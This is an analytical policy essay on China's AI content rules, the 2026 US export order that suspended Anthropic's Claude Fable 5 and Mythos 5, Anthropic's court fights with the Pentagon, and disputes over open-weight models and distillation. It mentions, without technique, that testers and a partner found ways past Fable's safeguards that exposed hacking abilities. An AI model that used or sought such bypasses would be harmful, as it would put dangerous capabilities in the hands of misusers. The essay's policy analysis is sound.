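China Media Project argues that the first priority of China's AI rules is "control for political ends". The binding rules support this, since the standard has the most tests in the most politically sensitive areas. Sheehan and Singer, who take Chinese concern about severe risks seriously, agree that political content has been the main driver of binding regulation. The regulator that handles chatbot filings also summoned Nvidia, a move that suited China's industrial policy.

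China Media Project also tested the approved models by asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave only a stock answer about the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures, and the third named some programmes but added praise for official ones. Three answers are a small sample, but they are consistent with what the rules require. China Media Project adds that some lists of catastrophic AI risks include helping an authoritarian government shape public opinion, and on that view China's safety rules make one of those risks worse.

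The Chinese Communist Party controlled information long before anyone worried about chatbots, and would have done so without AI safety advocates. Its censorship rules benefit from the association with AI safety mostly abroad, where readers see the English word "safety" and give the rules some of the goodwill that scientists earned by warning about disasters.

The opposite view is that critics who see only censorship overlook regulatory powers that few governments have. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion piece in Eco-Business, argues that China's extensive rules challenge the idea that global governance must begin with those of the United States and its allies. Chinese officials can test a chatbot before its launch, demand details of its training data and take it offline, while the American centre depends on voluntary agreements with companies. If Chinese officials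 decided that every public model must refuse to help design a virus, they could add test questions about this at the next monthly update, and more than a thousand filed services would have to respond.

China's rules have gaps where they matter most for severe risks. A list of keywords can stop a chatbot from discussing a massacre but can't measure how well a model writes attack code. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that developers use only internally, although a loss of control might begin there. They regulate services in China but not the weights that Chinese companies release for anyone to download. The filters on a filed Chinese service might have caught some of the attack requests that Kimi K3 accepted in the British and American tests, but people who download the weights don't have to use those filters.

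For now, the first view describes the binding rules better, and the second describes what the same officials could do if they chose. More speeches and frameworks will not show which view is right about the future, because we would expect them under either one. The contents of the government's own tests would help, as would its reasons for refusals, but the regulator's November notice gave only the number of approvals. A pass mark for biological or hacking risks would be good evidence of concern about safety, especially if it also applied to internal models and to weights before release.

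The best evidence that China is concerned about misuse would be a decision that went against its other interests. For example, officials might hold back a popular open-weight model because it is too good at hacking, even though it obeys every political rule. Export licences will offer a similar test once the October list is final. If the commerce ministry refuses a licence for a low-value model that writes malware well and grants one for a more valuable model that doesn't, its concern about misuse is probably real. If it refuses licences according to commercial value instead, its main reason was industrial.

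## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, four months before China published its draft list, the US Commerce Department used export licensing to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These were the most capable models offered by Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking for the US government to have the power to block dangerous models.

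Officials defended the order with an argument Anthropic had made, that a model this good at hacking needs reliable safeguards. Some onlookers concluded that the company had got what it asked for. Others suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

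### From release to recall and back

Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, but Anthropic had added safeguards so that it could sell Fable to the public. It supplied Mythos only to selected users.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House publishes an executive order that sets up voluntary federal oversight of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
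| 10 June | Amodei's essay asks for a power to block dangerous models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them |
| 26 June | The government lets a limited group of American users have Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised the concern with the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so Jassy had little to gain from a false alarm.

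The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that the first talks failed. The two sides reached a deal by the end of the month.

### How an export licence reached users inside the United States

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, although nothing has left Texas. This is called a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence first. The Commerce Department applied this idea to the two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's withdrawal notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport".

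The order therefore applied to a French analyst at a bank in New York and a Canadian researcher on Anthropic's staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had never checked its customers' citizenship and could not start doing so in an evening.

The June order used export controls in a new way, to restrict the use of a model that stayed on its maker's servers. The Biden administration's abandoned 2025 rule would have controlled exports of model weights. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the order but thought the government probably had the authority to issue it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

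This kind of export licence requirement is also quick to impose and hard to challenge. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or holding a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other agencies.

The executive order of 2 June, by contrast, called for a framework for voluntary cooperation between companies and federal overseers, so it gave officials no way to stop a release. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, quoted in Just Security, wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding. Ten days later the government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 outside that framework, a step far more drastic than the binding rules its critics had wanted. It had also given up a source of early warning when President Trump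 revoked the Biden order, which would have had the Commerce Department collect the results of companies' safety tests.

The order looks even stranger given a presidential memorandum of 5 June that told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on. A week later the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

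### What Anthropic agreed to

DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, address them proactively, and cooperate with the government. The company had also added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also committed to giving federal testers its frontier models before release and assigning research teams to the government's concerns. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it would develop a common scale for rating the severity of ways around a model's safeguards, and a shared plan for responding to them.

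A common scale is a sensible goal, since the two sides had disagreed on this point. The promise of testing before release changed less than it seems to, because by Anthropic's account the US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers also took part, and the testing took thousands of hours in total. The deal did add pressure to keep cooperating. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and Bove notes that the government's ability to switch off its products at will was a risk to the sale.

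These terms bound only one company. Anthropic said it hoped they would become the basis of rules for the whole industry, but Congress had not voted on any of them.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The earlier dispute left a far better record because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce documents. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts.

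American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

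On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the country needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to believe together, because a company cannot easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

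Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March.

Hegseth dismissed the safety argument instead of using it, so this was not co-optation. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and his January memo on AI had promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying about their new contract "just straight up lies". The dispute matters here because less than four months later the same administration was appealing to safety against the same company.

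### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, including the president's instruction to agencies. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

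The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that Congress passed after reports of attacks on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
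| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government should have heard Anthropic first | Urgency allowed a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Designation and wider bans set aside | Designation stands |

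Lin's reasons show how a pretext can be detected. The whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. No agency had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic in the years before. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." In court, Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. When Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. Michael had also written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which is close to an admission that the government was objecting to the company's speech.

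Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the fullest account of the opinion, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had a real operational worry. Anthropic decides what each new version of Claude will do by training it, and a military cannot rely on old versions forever. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. The company called this a misunderstanding, but Michael said it had raised doubts about whether Claude would keep working when needed. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

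The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same case in more political terms. The institute, which is close to President Trump, argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could. But it does not explain why Hegseth's February announcement required even a firm that makes army boots to stop using Claude for its accounts, a wider ban that the D.C. Circuit did not uphold.

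Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against foreign spying has become a way to coerce suppliers.

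On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects them to agree, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November. A government appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

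### The official account of the June order

The government never published a full explanation of the June order. The closest thing to one was a statement by David Sacks, an investor who had led the Trump White House's work on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduces the statement and answers it point by point.

Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, which exposed Mythos's hacking abilities to people who should not have them. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks said the administration would lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute and said he was surprised that a company known for safety had put its product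 first.

Anthropic called the order an overreaction. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method for bypassing safeguards, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already public. It added that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic distinguished narrow methods from a "universal" one, which would unlock most of a model's hacking abilities, and said that no tester had found a universal method for Fable. It argued that no company can yet block every narrow method, so recalling models on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases.

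This account comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake and bases its judgement of the danger largely on its own tests. thezvi notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had already substantially bypassed Fable's safeguards before launch and had reported progress towards a universal method of doing so. Anthropic disclosed this in its documentation. An official who knew about the British result might reasonably have taken a new report from Amazon more seriously than Anthropic did.

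The two accounts also omit exactly what the administration asked for, and neither side published the request. A refusal to close one gap would look stubborn, because Anthropic could probably have done it in days, but no company could have agreed to promise that nobody would find another.

### What the evidence says about purpose

The best reason to think that officials meant what they said is that the government lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. Sacks's statement is more useful than most official explanations because it contained a prediction that this would happen if the order was about a flaw. A government that mainly wanted to cripple Anthropic could have kept the order in place for months while the company was preparing to sell shares.

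Lutnick's words suggest that the order had a broader aim. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could cover much more than one fault in its safeguards. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials may have wanted to show that a company could not refuse such a request.

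The order was a poor fit for the stated risk. It restricted only foreigners, though a criminal in Ohio can misuse a hacking tool as easily as one in Moscow. It also covered Mythos 5, which was limited to selected users and did not depend on Fable's extra safeguards to prevent misuse. A fault in those safeguards therefore does not explain why approved users in allied countries had to lose access. An innocent explanation for some of this is that Congress had given no agency the power to recall an AI model, and export law was the closest available substitute. Officials may also have foreseen that Anthropic would have to shut the models down entirely, in which case the restriction on foreigners was a legal means of recalling them.

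Whether the government treated Anthropic worse than its rivals depends on whether one compares what the bypass was shown to do or what it could do. If other models could produce everything in the demonstration, danger does not explain why officials acted against Anthropic alone. But the method might do more than the demonstration showed, and the government may have been worried about that. A gap in Fable's safeguards potentially gave access to Mythos, which Anthropic itself had described as unusually dangerous. The same gap in a weaker model would matter less. Officials could have settled the question by publishing a standard, such as a level of hacking ability that no bypass may unlock, and applying it to every company. The June letter contained no such standard, so OpenAI and Google could not know whether they were next.

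The order took one of the country's best models away from American businesses for more than two weeks and alarmed allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". An administration proud of its light-touch regulation would not do this casually. But it was not consistently willing to make sacrifices for security. At the same time it was allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, and Ball found it baffling that a government could want advanced chips to go to China while keeping its best models from Britain. Arguing that a finished model is more dangerous than a chip is a weak defence of this combination, because the chips' buyers can use them to train their own models, with whatever safeguards they like.

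The suspicion that the June order was revenge rests mostly on Lin's findings, which apply to it only partly. They concern what the president and Hegseth did in February and March, while Lutnick's Commerce Department issued the order. The department was also a defendant in Lin's court, for removing Anthropic's products after the president's instruction, and it lost on free speech and due process, but that case did not cover the June order. Still, the president had personally called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in February, and on 3 June, nine days before the order, Hegseth rejected the company's request to reconsider the designation. Relations had improved between those events, with the White House calling in Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos.

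The most likely explanation is that Amazon's warning frightened officials who knew too little about safeguards to judge how serious it was, and whose history with Anthropic made them quicker to act harshly and slower to believe the company. If so, the order was mostly a clumsy use of a safety argument by people who believed it. Retaliation remains possible. Lin was able to check the Pentagon's account against its emails and the dates on its memos, but nobody has been able to do the same for the Commerce Department's account, and the exemptions in export law make it less likely that anyone will.

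### Whether Anthropic "asked for this"

Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the episode on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." Many people online made the same point with a joke in which Anthropic begs for regulation, gets export controls, and protests that it did not mean like this. Sacks made a similar point, reminding readers that Anthropic had promoted the idea of Mythos as a cyberweapon and had called for rules.

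In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked the government to require testing for frontier models, as it does for aircraft, and to have their release "blocked or reversed" if they fell short.

| Amodei's proposal, 10 June | The order, 12 June |
|---|---|
| Covers every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Covered two models from one company |
| A qualified third party tests each model | Followed a warning from Amazon, with no published assessment |
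| Applies only to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other risks | Apparently concerned hacking, though the letter gave no details |
| The government may block or reverse a release if the risk is unacceptable | Reversed a release in practice |
| Includes protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Included none that anyone outside could see |
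| Rests on a law passed by Congress | Rested on a letter from the Commerce Secretary |
| Democracies share the benefits of AI with one another | Shut out citizens of allied democracies and of rivals alike |

Critics are right about more than Anthropic's defenders usually admit. Amodei did want the government to be able to take a model off the market after release, and hacking was the first risk on his list. His essay also argued for export controls, though on chips and chipmaking machines for adversaries. A proper blocking power would sometimes be used quickly and without a hearing, as when the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019. But the regulator published the order and its reasons, and it grounded every plane of that type, whichever American airline flew it. The June order lacked both features, which are roughly what Amodei meant by protection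 against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The usual reply to the charge is that people can support a power without supporting every use of it. Someone who wants a medicines regulator to be able to recall drugs can still object when it recalls one company's painkiller without giving a reason and leaves a similar one on the shelves. Mowshowitz compares the critics to people who say that a man who complained of a cold house cannot object when someone burns it down. Anthropic took the same position on the day of the order, repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

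Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes most of what Anthropic wants, which makes his criticism of the order more credible. He thought the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" and understood the temptation to gloat, but he still called the order outrageous and asked people to judge it on its merits. Some of the investors who had attacked Biden's much milder reporting rules did not judge it that way. Ball accused one of them, Marc Andreessen, of welcoming controls on models when they hit a company he disliked.

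The reply rebuts the claim that Anthropic had no right to complain, but it doesn't address LeCun's claim about what caused the order. Officials were probably readier to see Fable as a weapon because Anthropic had spent months warning them about Mythos. But British and American hacking tests published in July showed that the warnings were largely true. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would have learned of these abilities from their own testers or from the first serious attack, and the lack of warning might have frightened them more. The essay itself is very unlikely to have contributed to the order, since it appeared only two days earlier.

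A more awkward question for Amodei is why he proposed giving this government a blocking power three months after it had tried to blacklist his company. He plainly saw the danger, since his essay insists on protection against political favouritism. But the essay does not say what that protection would be, leaving the detail to a separate legislative proposal, even though this was the part of the plan that most needed explaining after February.

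Withdrawing the proposal would not have helped Anthropic in June, however, because the government used export control powers that Congress had granted in 2018 to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Passing Amodei's law would not by itself prevent a repeat. A Commerce Secretary who found the new process too slow, or its requirements for evidence too strict, could still impose export controls by letter, unless Congress also limited their use against models already on sale.

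## What these episodes cost AI safety advocates

In July 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic fell out with much of the technology industry over Chinese AI models. Its critics suspected that the company's safety proposals were a way to protect its business. AI safety advocates have reason to worry about such suspicions, because they have little power of their own and need other people to believe them. They could have lost four things:

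- the trust of the public
- their standing with one political party
- possible allies, such as civil-liberties groups, open-source developers and researchers abroad
- their credibility in talks with China

Some of the evidence is measurement, such as polls, votes and lists of signatures, and some is testimony from people who took part. Much of it is only assertion, where a writer says advocates have damaged their reputation but doesn't show who thinks less of them.

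### Politico's report on the Washington fellows

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI.

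The funder also had ties to the companies such a law would cover. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it.

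A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources, which would help start-ups and independent researchers. Whether that is right depends on the threshold a law sets. A licence requirement that starts at a very high level of computing power would not burden a university, but a start-up growing towards that level would find the paperwork harder to manage than OpenAI would. The two companies that critics expected to benefit also disagreed publicly about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

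Some of the details looked secretive. Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a licensing proposal to several people and asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND, a think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Alstott said about 40 congressional staff had already seen the proposal, and RAND explained that it was not final. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks, but a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes. The law allows non-profits to pay such fellows, and both supporters and critics told Politico that Congress had too few staff who understood technology.

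These complaints were about money and access, and would have applied even if no government had misused a safety argument. Jacobin then tied the same funder to a government policy by claiming that CSET had steered the chip controls. By the summer of 2026, people close to President Trump were making the charge too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) lists David Sacks among those who warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules making it harder for smaller competitors to release anything.

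### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot set off the July dispute with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American businesses were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, which together could discourage companies from using Chinese models even without an outright ban.

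They also had a blacklist available, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to deal with. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing.

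Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two reasons for acting against Chinese models. He said they should meet the same standards as American models, and that Chinese companies might have built theirs by theft. Axios noted that the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models, and 25 companies signed it on 24 July. The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 companies and organisations. The letter argues that open-weight models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them after release, but argues that relying on a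 few closed models is dangerous too. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list but signed within days. That left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

On 27 July Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubted the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine programme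 takes years.

The critics were not satisfied. The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Compulsory testing would indeed restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add safeguards and monitor its users. Neither remedy works for an open model, so a strict test of dangerous abilities could prevent the most capable open models from ever being released. However, Amodei's proposal exempts less capable models, the kind most small developers make.

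The Next Web saw an inconsistency with Anthropic's position in June, when the company protested that restricting Fable 5 achieved little because other models had the same ability. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic used similar reasoning to argue against a ban in July.

Accusations of commercial motive continued into the autumn. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in November, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that the big American companies were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their advantage. The companies that signed the open-weights letter had their own interests. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

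| | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No early restrictions on open-weight models | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Software companies that signed | Free choice of models | Pay less when they can use open models |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but wants a national framework and opposes distillation | Sells closed models that cheap copies undercut |
| Anthropic | No ban, but compulsory testing, tighter chip controls and action on distillation | Sells closed models and already pays for extensive testing |

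Everyone's argument suited their business, so that alone cannot show who was sincere. Statements against a speaker's interest are more useful. Amodei made one when he rejected the idea of a ban, which would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals. He risked little by saying so, though, because most of the industry had already opposed the idea.

### The distillation advisory and what the government did

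To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it. Amodei objected that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow, and so partly escape the export controls.

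The government took up this complaint from the companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms of distilling their models before the White House did in April. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It advises American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

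AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, partly to make up for scarce chips. The importance of this practice, known as distillation, is less certain. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

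Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with when the models were available. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after mid-2025, many months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Masnick had already doubted this in July because Fable 5 had been available for only three days in June and roughly two weeks in July. That objection is reasonable but not decisive, since a developer can use distilled answers in the last and shortest stage of training.

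The advisory's summary describes the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership" and does not mention weapons or models that escape control. The agencies were therefore openly defending an industry and did not need a safety argument to do it.

Washington did not ban Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October it had not put their developers on the Entity List either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile introduced defences that it said cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, and Sacks suggested such measures made government action less urgent.

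Congress was considering narrower rules. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's annual defence bill would do much the same for the Pentagon. Both would restrict models based on who made them. That makes some sense for a government worried about hidden back doors in its own software, but it has little to do with how much harm a criminal could do with a model.

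Anthropic thus paid a price in reputation over a ban that it had opposed and the government never imposed.

### Polls and the November elections

Americans strongly favoured AI rules before the disputes of 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey measured support for a policy, and people can want strict rules while distrusting the campaigners who ask for them.

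Public support for AI safety may also be shallow. Leicht's 2025 *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* argues that voters approve of safety rules when pollsters ask about them, but leave AI safety out when they list the issues they care about most. Leicht thinks this is partly because the movement's founders chose to persuade elites and largely ignore the general public. If Leicht is right, advocates had less public trust to lose than the polls suggest.

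The midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because candidates and campaign groups had a reason to exploit any hostility to AI safety. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that campaign groups favouring safety had done well, that the AI industry's groups had done poorly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

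The result makes a large loss of public trust unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. Few voters were judging people who warn about extinction. Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates who raised AI talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

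### Standing with Republicans

The evidence of partisan harm to advocates is better, though most of it is testimony. In Leicht's account of how it happened, politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Those experts could add their own proposals to the briefing, and could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about restraining big technology companies.

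By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and AI safety had gained a reputation as Biden-era regulation. An aide could learn from one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly disputed California AI safety bill. Experts who had once seemed neutral now looked like lobbyists for one side. Leicht thought AI safety had become "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but not close enough to the Democrats for them to fight for it.

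Officials' conduct supports this account. JD Vance used a speech in Paris to attack excessive regulation, and Howard Lutnick linked safety to censorship when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute. Leicht also observed that advocates were still seen as partisan after adding tough export controls to their platform, so an alliance with China hawks had won them little goodwill.

Republicans still supported some of what safety advocates wanted. In the Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans supported keeping safety rules, compared with 88% of Democrats. Republican senators sponsored the main chip bills of 2026, and the Trump administration set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Amodei wrote in July that the administration's recent moves towards testing had "heartened" him. Advocates seem to have lost the label "AI safety" and their reputation for neutrality, but several of their policies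 survived under other names.

Advocates lost this standing because opponents of the Biden administration came to dislike their arguments after the administration adopted them. This was not really co-optation, since the administration, as far as anyone can tell, largely believed the arguments. The Democratic gains of 2026 could make the problem worse if AI safety becomes another issue that one party supports and the other blocks.

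### Developers, researchers and civil-liberties groups

The July letter is the closest thing to a measure of the allies safety advocates lost. Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, all important to open-source software or open AI research, signed it to oppose the kind of restriction they feared safety arguments would justify. But an organization can oppose a policy without losing confidence in everyone who works on safety. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, also signed, and Amodei agreed with much of the text.

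Signatures also don't show that anyone changed sides. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, told Axios in July 2026 that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Safety advocates did not lose his support over the dispute, because he had already told Politico in 2023 that talk of catastrophic AI risk bordered on "fearmongering".

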